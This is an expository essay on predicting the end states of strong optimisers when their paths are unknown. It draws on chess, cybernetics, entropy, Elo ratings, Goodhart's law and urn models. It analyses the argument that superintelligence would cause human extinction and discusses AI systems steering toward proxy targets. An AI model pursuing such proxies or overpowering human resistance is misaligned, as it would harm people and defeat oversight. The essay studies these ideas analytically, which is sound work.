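# Predicting where strongly optimised systems end up when the route is unknown

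## What it means to predict the end of a process but not its course

People can often predict how a process will end without knowing how it will get there. A beginner playing a strong chess engine will lose, but nobody in the room can predict the moves. An end-state claim is a prediction that a process will finish in a stated class of outcomes, made without forecasting the steps that lead there. The path is the sequence of states between now and the end.

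The best-known current claim about an end state concerns superintelligence, an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning in the real world. Some researchers hold that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, humanity will die out, whatever happens along the way. Critics answer that people who cannot forecast the next few years of AI should not be sure how it will end. Both sides use everyday examples, which need some care because they work for quite different reasons.

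### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

The standard examples come from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk. In one of them, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. If asked to predict the next move, he would guess the best one he could find, whichever man was playing. This raises the question of what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

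Yudkowsky says his belief is about the final position. "Kasparov wins" is an outcome class, a set of final states that count as the same result even though they differ in detail. Yudkowsky thinks this class is more probable than a draw or a win for Kasparov's opponent, Mr. G, and how much more probable depends on how much better he thinks Kasparov is. Chess rating systems express this relationship as a formula. The class includes an enormous number of positions, but the belief still has content because he would be wrong if the game ended in any of an enormous number of others.

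In the other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He has no idea which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident before he gets in that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

This is an unusual way to predict. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from their current positions and running a model forward step by step. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin on a table turns over once a minute, we can work out which face will show after a hundred minutes without picturing every turn. But the same shortcut also works for every minute in between. The passenger's method predicts arrival at the airport but not the turn taken at any junction, and it doesn't even need the starting point.

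The prediction does need some facts about the driver. The friend has to want the passenger to catch the flight, plan well enough to get there, and know the city. The friend is an example of an optimiser, a process that moves a system towards states ranking high by some criterion, whether by planning, feedback or selection. The states that rank high by the optimiser's own criterion are its target, whether or not anyone intended them. For example, a friend who has misheard and believes the flight leaves from the city's other airport will drive there just as reliably.

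An optimiser's strength depends on both how small a share of the possible outcomes it can reliably reach and how large a disturbance it can correct. For example, more drivers can get round a closed street than can get round a flooded bridge with forty minutes left to arrive.

### Vingean uncertainty

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. The difficulty is general. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict each of its moves.

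Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the state of mind of an observer who grows less sure of a program's exact actions and surer of the final outcome as the program becomes more capable. Its entry on the term adds that this contradicts the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Arbital makes the point precise with a thought experiment. Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. You can always do this in a well-calibrated way, since with twenty legal moves and no better idea you can give each one 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are then the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

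A surprising move also affects your chances differently depending on which opponent plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move to which you gave 1%, its search has probably found something you missed, and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked one you rightly thought poor, and your chances have improved.

In theory this should be impossible. Multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of each complete game, and adding up the probabilities of the games that the machine wins gives its chance of winning. Anyone who could do that calculation would get the same number for both machines, and would go back and revise the list. But there are far too many games for anyone to do it. The belief that Deep Blue will win must therefore come from knowing what the program selects moves for and how well it does so, rather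 than from the guesses about moves.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument for a current chess engine, Stockfish 17, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that a surprising move from a stronger player teaches the onlooker something new about what follows from the rules of chess. They then argue that as an AI in the real world gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it was steering toward. Whether humanity and an AI are opponents, as two chess players are, is a separate dispute.

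Arbital notes that the argument can break down even in games, if the domain is very simple and closed. An adult who knows noughts and crosses already knows the best play, so no opponent, however clever, can surprise them with a better move.

An opponent's odd move is bad news only if you already have grounds to think the opponent is strong. Kasparov's record gives you those grounds, but a stranger in the park who plays a bizarre third move may be a master or a beginner. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with a quotation from Yudkowsky that distinguishes the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator. Over a few moves, the two can look the same to an observer.

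### Four reasons an end can be easier to foresee than the middle

A process can also have unpredictable steps and a predictable end when nothing is steering it. In a later discussion of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that he could not predict one toss of a fair coin but could be quite confident that many tosses would come out close to half heads, and the coin is presumably not an intelligent optimiser. He suggested leaving unpredictable steps out of the argument. Under the original *Belief in Intelligence*, another reader had made a similar objection using pinball. Nobody can calculate the ball's route off the bumpers, but everybody knows it ends in the hole at the bottom, and this doesn't make gravity intelligent.

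The objectors are right that unpredictable steps don't show that a process is an optimiser. Their examples involve other mechanisms, of which at least four are worth distinguishing.

The coin is a case of averaging, in which chance deviations in one direction cancel those in the other when there are enough of them. Climate is predictable in the same way. Anyone can say that Chicago will be warmer next July than next January, even though no forecaster can say whether it will rain there sixty days from now.

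A chemical reaction settles into equilibrium. When a spark ignites a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, the reaction passes through many short-lived fragments that are hard to observe, but it ends in water because water is the stable state under those conditions. Similarly, the pinball ends up at the bottom of the table because it can still roll downwards from nearly every other point.

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any instant, and physicists cannot predict which by measuring it. But after an hour it has almost certainly decayed, because the risk accumulates. In the same way, a steady 1% chance of an accident each year becomes a 63% chance of at least one over a century.

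Other systems steer towards a target, as Kasparov and the driver do. William James described the difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if someone puts a card in the way, they press against it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed", whereas the filings follow a fixed path and may not reach the magnet.

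We can find out which mechanism is at work by interfering with the process. Loading the coin shifts the share of heads to a new value, where it stays. Plugging the hole in the pinball table makes the ball come to rest somewhere else. One reply to the pinball objection was that water under gravity does not run uphill a little in order to run downhill a lot later. By contrast, a driver will go north for a mile to reach a bridge that leads south, and a chess player will give up a queen to win the game.

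The border between optimisers and other systems isn't perfectly sharp. One commenter gave the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 20°C. He could predict the temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating would switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He argued that the thermostat, the driver and Kasparov are the same case; in each, the actions vary because something selects them to produce a constant result. That seems correct, and the thermostat counts as an optimiser by feedback. It is a weak one, though, because it fails if all the windows are open in January, whereas a person would close them. Other commenters thought that everything optimises to some degree, which would leave the word with little use.

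Evidence from one mechanism does not carry over to another. Climate, chemistry and decay show that the end of a process can sometimes be predicted without knowing the middle, but they don't support the claim that a particular AI system would reach its target, because none of them contains anything with a target.

Writers on AI mix these mechanisms fairly often. According to *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is possible without tracing each molecule. The ice cube is an example of settling into equilibrium. It illustrates what they mean by an easy call, but it isn't evidence that AI is one. The same review reports that they give no date and claim only that AI eventually crosses the threshold of superintelligence. That claim has the form of an accumulating hazard, with many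 developers and many years. A claim about what such a system does once it exists is about steering. The two claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader could accept either and reject the other.

### The comparison in bits

"The end is easier to predict than the course" can mean two things, and one of them is trivially true. Separating them takes a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the usual one. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

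H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A certain result has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and eight equally likely results 3 bits.

Let X be the whole path and f(X) the outcome class in which it ends. The class is a function of the path, because anyone who knows every move of a game knows who won. It follows that

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the path that remains for someone who already knows the class. That term cannot be negative, so the entropy of the class never exceeds the entropy of the path. A hundred tosses of a fair coin carry 100 bits, and the number of heads among them about 4.4. An engine that makes forty moves, each from twenty options that look equally likely to its opponent, produces a path of about 173 bits, and if the opponent gives it a 99% chance of winning and 1% of anything else, the result carries 0.08. The gap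 looks impressive. But it appears whenever someone boils a long record down to a few categories, and it would appear for dice.

A substantive claim that the end of a process is easier to predict than its course compares the system's state at two times. The test is whether the same question about the system has a less uncertain answer at the later time than at the earlier one. A running count of heads in fair coin tosses fails this test, because uncertainty about the count grows from 1 bit after one toss to 4.4 bits after a hundred. An atom with a half-life of one minute passes for the question "has it decayed?", because after the first minute the answer is increasingly likely to be yes.

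| Time | Chance that the atom is still there | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 93% | 0.35 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 25% | 0.81 |
| 5 minutes | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 0.011 |

In the last row, the chance of survival is 1/1024, so the entropy is (1/1024) × 10 + (1023/1024) × log₂(1024/1023) ≈ 0.0098 + 0.0014 = 0.0112 bits.

Uncertainty in the table rises before it falls. Six seconds in, the safe guess is that nothing has happened, and it is usually right. This helps explain why someone with a confident view of the end can't beat the experts on next year. Next year may be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the end, because things mostly stay as they are, or it may fall in the middle stretch, where uncertainty peaks.

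Climate is a poor example of a process whose end is easier to predict than its course. The average temperature of the 2090s is far easier to predict than the weather on one afternoon in 2095, but it isn't easier to predict than the average of the 2040s, because emissions and policy have fifty more years in which to diverge. Pointing to climate in defence of a forecast about AI therefore shows only that an average is easier to predict than a detail. A game against a much stronger engine is a better example. For example, the weaker player might think the engine is 60% likely to be ahead after ten moves and 99% likely to have won by the end (the figures are invented for illustration). If a win counts as being ahead, the player's uncertainty about whether the engine is ahead falls from 0.97 bits after ten moves to 0.08 bits at the end.

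A low-entropy forecast can still be wrong, however, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. The probabilities for the atom come from a well-measured half-life, but for most processes that people argue about, forecasters have to supply their own estimates.

### Writing a claim that someone can judge

A usable end-state claim has six parts: the outcome class, the horizon (the date or event by which the class must hold), the conditions under which the claim applies, the optimiser, its target, and the margin by which it surpasses the obstacles it faces. When no optimiser is involved, as with the atom, the mechanism replaces the last three parts.

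| Part | Drive to the airport | Extinction claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome class | Passenger at the terminal | No humans alive |
| Horizon | Before check-in closes | Often missing |
| Conditions | Car works, at least one road open | Someone builds a superintelligence by methods like today's |
| Optimiser | The friend | The AI system |
| Target | The right airport, in time | Usually left open |
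| Margin | Knows the city, has time to spare | Far better than humans at planning |

The right-hand column specifies neither a target nor a time horizon. If the target stays open, "it will reach whatever destination it steers toward" does not yet name a class of outcomes, and someone can accept the claim while believing that the destination is pleasant. Concluding "no humans alive" requires a further premise, that nearly all the targets such a system might acquire are incompatible with human survival, and the chess example does not support that premise. Because the claim also has no time horizon, no amount of waiting counts as evidence against it.

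This kind of prediction deliberately leaves out the path. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares includes a story of how extinction could happen, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, another of its companion pages, that the story "isn't a prediction", which is consistent with predicting only the outcome. A critic who finds one step of the story implausible has therefore not yet challenged the claim about the outcome, and finding the story gripping is no extra reason to believe that claim.

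The most common fault in such predictions is an outcome class so wide that almost anything would fall inside it. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* was responding to the proposal that nature optimises for entropy, since gases reliably spread out and heat evens out. He replied that this amounts to being 99.9999% sure that the outcome will lie in a class containing 99.9999% of all states, and added, "You know nothing." A state picked at random would fall in that class with the same probability.

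The claims that AI will transform society, or that the future will not be what its builders had in mind, have the same weakness. The second has been true of most inventions. One way to check such a claim is to ask how likely the class of outcomes would be without the optimiser. If it would be about as likely, the claim contains no information about the optimiser. A car that turned at random for forty minutes would hardly ever end up at the airport, so nearly all of the passenger's confidence in the prediction comes from what they know about the friend.

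*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, has a habit of mind that helps here. In place of "What will happen?" he tries to ask of each possibility whether it is allowed to happen or prohibited, and he expects few propositions about the future to be forced. An end-state claim prohibits things. If its author can't list any, it needs a narrower class. (One can overdo this. "At door 4 of the terminal by 14:05" prohibits a great deal and will probably be wrong.)

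The phrase "whatever happens on the way" also implies convergence, meaning that different starting points or histories lead to the same class of outcome. The opposite is path dependence, where early or accidental events decide the outcome. A system can show both. Rain that falls near a watershed runs down to a sea, but a gust of wind may decide which sea. All the starting points that lead to the same final state or set of states form a basin of attraction, and a prediction of the end state is more reliable the further the system currently is from the basin's edge. The direct way to test for convergence is a replay test, which involves running the process many times, from the same start or from different ones, to see which features recur. This is possible in chess, where players can have a rematch, but not for events that happen only once.

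A process may also reach an outcome without staying there, as when a room warms and then cools. Lock-in means that a feature of the world, once set, persists for a very long time and resists change. Extinction is locked in by definition, but most other outcomes that people predict for AI would need a separate argument for lock-in.

An intermediate prediction is something that should be observed before the end if a claim about the end state is true, so people can use it to test the claim early. The passenger cannot predict the next turn, but he can predict that the car will not stop at a cinema and that after half an hour the road signs will start to show aeroplanes. Arbital argues that this sort of inference can work even when the target is unknown. For example, someone who dug up an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently without knowing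 what the power was for. An end-state claim that yields no intermediate predictions may still be true, but people cannot test it until the end arrives, and if that end is extinction, nobody will be left to learn the result.

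## Establish how strongly the system steers towards its target

To judge a prediction that an optimiser will bring about some end state, we need some idea of how strong the optimiser is. Researchers have proposed measuring how unlikely its result would be by chance, how much interference it can recover from, and how many different disturbances it can counteract. A system can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

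### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts how small a target the optimiser hit. Rank all the possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such formulas, calculates that reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

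To use the formula, we must know the optimiser's preference ordering and have a way to weigh the possible outcomes. Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which is rarely sensible outside a puzzle. The review therefore uses a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the optimiser had not acted. The result then depends heavily on the default. One commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same meal scores far fewer bits in Berkeley. The commenter thought that finding the right default was basically the whole problem.

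A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores the same number of bits whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. The review considers measures that would account for this difference, but one of them changes when a terrible outcome with no chance of happening is added, and the review leaves the problem open.

Bits measure the result, not the work behind it. In another example from the comments, one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that a fool with the password to an enormous abandoned bank account would outscore Einstein. The measure can also be far too low. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can score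 at most 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

That ceiling matters for end-state claims because they often concern a yes-or-no result. If the result has a 50% chance by default, producing it counts as at most 1 bit of optimisation, however much resistance the optimiser could have overcome.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser, since a 10-bit result would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A reader objected that this ignores how likely the result would be if an optimiser were present. If any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one. The objection seems right, and it applies to claims about very powerful systems, since a mildly impressive result may be evidence for a modest optimiser but against an overwhelming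 one.

A single result may also be luck. Bits from separate tasks add up, so a robot that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 for two, though it is no stronger. One reader suggested averaging over the results we would expect from the system on a single task.

### Recovery from interference

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint focuses on how a system recovers from disturbance rather than on how improbable its outcome is. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if disturbed on the way. He doesn't give a single number for the strength of this tendency, but asks along how many dimensions the system can be disturbed, and how hard, before the tendency disappears.

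His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly nudges the guess in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next nudges bring it back to the same final answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this. Similarly, builders with a blueprint will replace a wall that somebody removed overnight. But if you shift one of several moving billiard balls a few inches, they will probably come to rest somewhere quite different.

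Flint writes that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer moves to its old target. The basin of his own program is smaller than he claims, because he includes every number the computer can represent. With the step size in his code, the program still reaches its target if its guess is overwritten with 10. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414, the other number whose square is 2. Overwriting it with 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, until the numbers are too large for the computer. Someone who tested only small positive numbers would wrongly conclude that the program always reaches its target.

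A system that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot can cope if you move the vase, but a small change to the robot's own parts may stop it altogether. An equally small change to the memory that stores the destination makes the robot carry the vase just as well to a different place. Flint calls this property retargetability. A system can therefore be very good at reaching its target even when that target is easy to change. By contrast, a ball rolling into a valley is hard to redirect but weak at reaching its target, since a barrier halfway down stops it.

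The definition is broad enough to count the ball as an optimising system. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions have this result, although people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint's version also treats a near miss like any other miss, because a final state is either in the target set or outside it. The larger practical difficulty is that we learn the size of a basin by disturbing the system or understanding its mechanism, and we can do neither very well for a system that nobody has built yet.

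### How much variety a regulator can absorb

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on any regulator, which is anything that acts to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. He modelled regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome.

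His example has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. Keeping the outcome constant therefore means changing column for every new disturbance. After three disturbances there are no unused columns left, and the fourth must bring in a new outcome. So nine disturbances lead to at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

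V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

This is the law of requisite variety. It assumes that the regulator knows the disturbance before it acts, and that one response never gives the same outcome for two disturbances. If a response can give the same outcome for up to K disturbances, the minimum falls by a further log K. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes this reduction to buffering. For example, a thick wall protects against many kinds of weather without anyone choosing a response.

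Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment. No invention can overturn it, and it limits every regulator, however intelligent. But it sets only a minimum requirement. A regulator with plenty of responses may still choose the wrong ones, and counting disturbances ignores how large they are and how fast they arrive.

One of his exercises concerns a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, so he receives 576,000 bits a day about manoeuvres with a total variety of ten million. He can dictate 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. He can't answer every manoeuvre, but he may still win, because "the enemy retreats" is a wide outcome class and many different battles end in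 it. The law counts much more strongly against a claim that a system will control everything than against a claim that it will bring about one broad result.

Touchette and Lloyd proved a similar limit for physical systems in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. A controller that learns n bits about a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most n bits more than the best it could do without looking. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, neither choice makes the switch's position more certain. Looking gives the controller one bit, which is enough to make sure the switch is off.

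The physical limit doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's bits in the same way. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) found that one bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization. Seeing which of two buttons opens a safe provides only one bit of information, but the amount of optimization it unlocks depends on what is in the safe. The physical limit allows this because it starts from what the available actions could already achieve, and pressing a single button may achieve a great deal.

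Information also affects which deviations a system can correct. *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (Blumenthal and Reddy, 2026) models a large population of units, such as cells, that return to a desired arrangement by sharing a few signals. In the best design, feedback pushes only in directions that the signals carry information about. When signals are scarce, the design uses them for deviations that occur often or fade slowly.

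### What correction does to a noisy path

Many regulators detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. Ashby describes a water bath with a thermostat, which reacts to a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool. The steadier such a regulator keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances, so it can never regulate perfectly. A short calculation shows how well it can still regulate.

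Let x be the deviation from the target, starting at zero. At each step the system removes a fraction k of the deviation, and then a random shock arrives with mean 0 and variance 1:

next x = (1 − k) × x + shock.

Multiplying a quantity by (1 − k) multiplies its variance by (1 − k)², and the variances of independent quantities add. The variance v therefore follows

next v = (1 − k)² × v + 1.

Without correction, k is 0 and every step adds 1 to the variance, so the variance after 100 steps is 100. For any k between 0 and 2, the variance settles at the value that the equation leaves unchanged, v = 1 / (1 − (1 − k)²). This is 1/0.19 = 5.26 for k = 0.1 and 1/0.75 = 1.33 for k = 0.5. The last two columns below assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution.

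| Fraction removed per step | Variance after 100 steps | Typical deviation | Chance of ending within 1 unit | Chance of ending within 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 8% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 2.3 | 34% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 61% | over 99.99% |

The path noise is the same in all three rows, so an observer who knows the current position can predict the next one no better when k is 0.5 than when it is 0. Correction works by stopping old shocks from piling up. With k = 0.1, a shock keeps 35% of its size after ten steps and about 0.003% after a hundred, so the early history hardly matters by then.

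The table also shows that the accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the width of the outcome class. A forecast that the weak corrector will end within 5 units of the target is nearly always right, but a forecast that it will end within 1 unit is usually wrong. In Yudkowsky's terms, ending within 1 unit counts as at least 3.6 bits of optimisation, because the uncorrected system gets that close 8% of the time. This minimum is the same for both correctors, but the stronger one ends within 1 unit nearly twice as often.

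Stronger correction reduces the variance only up to k = 1, where it reaches its minimum of 1. It can't go lower because the latest shock always arrives after the correction. Above k = 1 the system overshoots, and at k = 1.9 the variance is back to 5.26.

Larger shocks can cancel out the advantage of stronger steering. If the shocks have variance 4, the system with k = 0.5 settles at 5.33, slightly worse than the system with k = 0.1 in calm conditions. We therefore can't predict from k alone which system will end closer to its target.

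### Margin over the opposition

In a game, most of the disturbance comes from the opponent. The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess turns this into a formula. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point lead gives 1/1.1 = 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/1.01 = 0.99.

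The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. A player rated 2800 has an expected score of 0.99 against someone rated 2000, and of 0.50 against another 2800. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2021) describes the scale as arbitrary in its regulations. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. So knowing that an optimiser is extremely capable is not enough to predict that it will win, because we also need to know what it is up against.

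An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Over a hundred games, 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Rounding can also mislead. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* reports that FIDE uses an expected score of 0.92 for a rating gap of 400 points and 1 for a gap of 750. Elo's formula gives 0.987 at 750, so the weaker player would still be expected to score about one point in 76 games.

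The margin is hard to estimate from an unbroken record of success. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, won all eleven of his games in some weaker tournaments against opponents rated 2250 or lower. Leaving draws aside, a player only 200 points ahead would win eleven in a row about 5% of the time, so the run by itself does little more than rule out smaller leads. We know Nakamura's lead was much larger because he also plays people who sometimes beat him. FIDE's regulations treat the rating difference after a perfect score as indeterminate and enter 800 points as a notional figure.

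The form of the contest also matters, because a prediction about the end state is much safer if it allows for setbacks than if it requires every step to succeed. For example, if the stronger player wins each game with probability 0.91 and there are no draws, they win a best-of-three match 98% of the time but win ten games in a row only 39% of the time.

When two strong optimisers oppose each other, their strength may cancel out. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. So does a provably correct checkers program playing a copy of itself, even though a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* called such a program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game.

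Outside games, the end can be predictable without being either side's target. Suppose that the feedback system has two correctors, one with its target at 0 and the other at 10, and that each removes 30% of the distance to its own target. The system settles around 5, with a variance of 1.19. If each corrector instead tries to remove the whole distance in one step, together they overshoot, the position jumps back and forth across the midpoint, and the variance reaches 100 after 100 steps. Either corrector alone would keep the variance at 1. Greater strength on both sides can therefore make the end harder to predict, though the example assumes that neither corrector takes the other into account, and intelligent opponents presumably would.

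### When the target is unknown

Knowing how strongly a system steers is of little use for prediction if nobody knows its target. According to Yudkowsky, some of the evidence goes into working out the optimiser's preferences and some into working out its power, and only what remains can support the view that there is an optimiser at all.

His example is a coin that gives a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails. Anyone can say afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that string, and the result would count as 30 bits of optimisation. But writing the target down also takes 30 bits, so the theory explains nothing. If the coin then produced the same string again, the theory would have predicted 30 flips without needing any more bits, and would deserve some attention. *Defining optimization* lists this trick of calling whatever happened the target among the difficult cases a good definition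 has to clarify.

There is reason to doubt that a system is steering towards a supposed target if people name the target only after seeing the result, revise it after every surprise, or could explain the behaviour equally well with several other targets. For example, Yudkowsky describes someone setting a switch that saves the world and also releases a photon of waste heat. A reader asked whether a different observer might see a photon-maximiser that had hit the switch by accident.

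More observation of the same kind won't show which target the system is steering towards. We need to see it in a situation where the candidate targets require different actions, such as a chance to release many photons without touching the switch. Similarly, the passenger whose friend may have the wrong airport in mind can't tell which one the friend is driving to until the two routes separate. Until then, a forecast should divide its probability among the possible targets, however well the system steers.

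### When the disturbance is too large

In the feedback calculation, the correction grows with the deviation without limit, but real systems have a maximum correction. Suppose k is 0.5, there are no random shocks, and the system can remove at most 2 units per step. A steady push of 1.5 units per step leaves the system 3 units off target, where the push and the correction balance. If the push doubles to 3, the correction reaches its maximum, and the deviation then grows by 1 unit at every step, exceeding 100 after 100 steps.

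A correction close to its maximum is a warning sign, even if the result still looks fine. For example, a heater that never switches off may not keep the room warm in colder weather. Slower recovery from shocks of the same size is another warning sign. A long record of success is little reassurance if all the past disturbances were mild.

A disturbance may also impair the optimiser itself. Ashby's examples include a driver who can't see through a wet windscreen, a signalman in fog, and a ship with a stuck rudder. The driver and the signalman have lost information, and the ship's crew has lost a way of acting. They are all as skilled as before but can correct much less.

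### When the system optimises a proxy

People often cannot measure what they want, so they select for something they can measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which is now usually called Goodhart's law. Flint mentions judging a nail factory by how many nails it produces relative to its costs. This measure is reasonable over the ordinary range, but a manager who pushed it as far as possible might make thin nails that bend under the hammer.

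Choosing the option that measures best can lead to disappointment even when the measure is unbiased and nobody games it. If 100 options all have a true value of 0, and each is measured with an error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best-looking option will appear about 2.5 units better than it is, on average. This happens because the option with the highest measurement is the one with the largest positive error. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. A wider search increases the overestimate, from about 1.5 units with ten options to 3.2 with a thousand.

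When the options differ in true value, selection brings some real gain. If the true values vary as much as the errors, the best-looking of 100 options appears about 3.5 units above average but is about 1.8 above. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, it appears 7.9 above average but is about 0.8 above.

A system that optimises a proxy may be very strong and reach that proxy reliably. If the forecaster has assumed that it is steering towards the intended target, more strength makes the forecast worse. A score that keeps rising while an independent check stays flat is a sign of this problem. In the example with equal options, a second measurement of the winner would average 0.

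The optimiser's curse can also distort the estimate of strength. Someone who sees only the best of a hundred runs of an AI system will overrate it, or underrate it if they see only the worst. A fairer estimate comes from fresh runs on tasks chosen in advance, with every result reported.

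## Test whether early accidents decide the result

Early shocks soon fade in a system that corrects its deviations. Other systems amplify these shocks, so even someone who knows such a system thoroughly may be unable to predict where it will end up. Mathematicians study this difference with urns of coloured balls, because a small change in the rule for adding balls can change whether early draws affect the final proportions of colours.

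### Three urns

Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned along with another ball of the same colour. As the draws continue, red's share of the balls settles towards a fixed value. That value differs between runs, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Suppose that k of the first n draws are red. Each colour's count rises by one whenever it comes up, and the total rises by one every time, so any particular order of those draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The number of possible orders is n!/(k!(n − k)!). Multiplying the two gives

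P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1).

The answer doesn't depend on k, so after ten draws, ten reds are exactly as likely as five. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), a textbook, notes that this looks surprising at first, since the rule favours whichever colour is ahead.

The first few draws largely settle the final share. The variance of red's share after n draws is n/(n + 2) of its eventual variance, or a third after one draw and 83% after ten. Later balls matter less because each is a smaller fraction of the urn. The share also has no tendency to return to its starting value. If red has 75% of the balls, the next ball added is red with probability 75%, so the expected share stays at 75%.

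If the reinforcement is more than proportional, one colour eventually takes every draw, but nobody can say beforehand which one. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, then with two red balls and one blue, red comes up with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3. Under this rule, the colour drawn first has a 54% chance of being the only one ever drawn, because 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.54. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) cites a general theorem of this kind, that under unbounded increasing returns one colour's share goes to 1 with certainty.

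In the third urn, you add a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. When red is ahead, you are more likely to draw red and so to add blue, which is why red's share settles at one half in every run. Once the urn holds 100 balls, red's share typically differs from one half by 0.03, compared with 0.29 in Pólya's urn. All three urns start with the same two balls and the same even chance, and differ only in their feedback.

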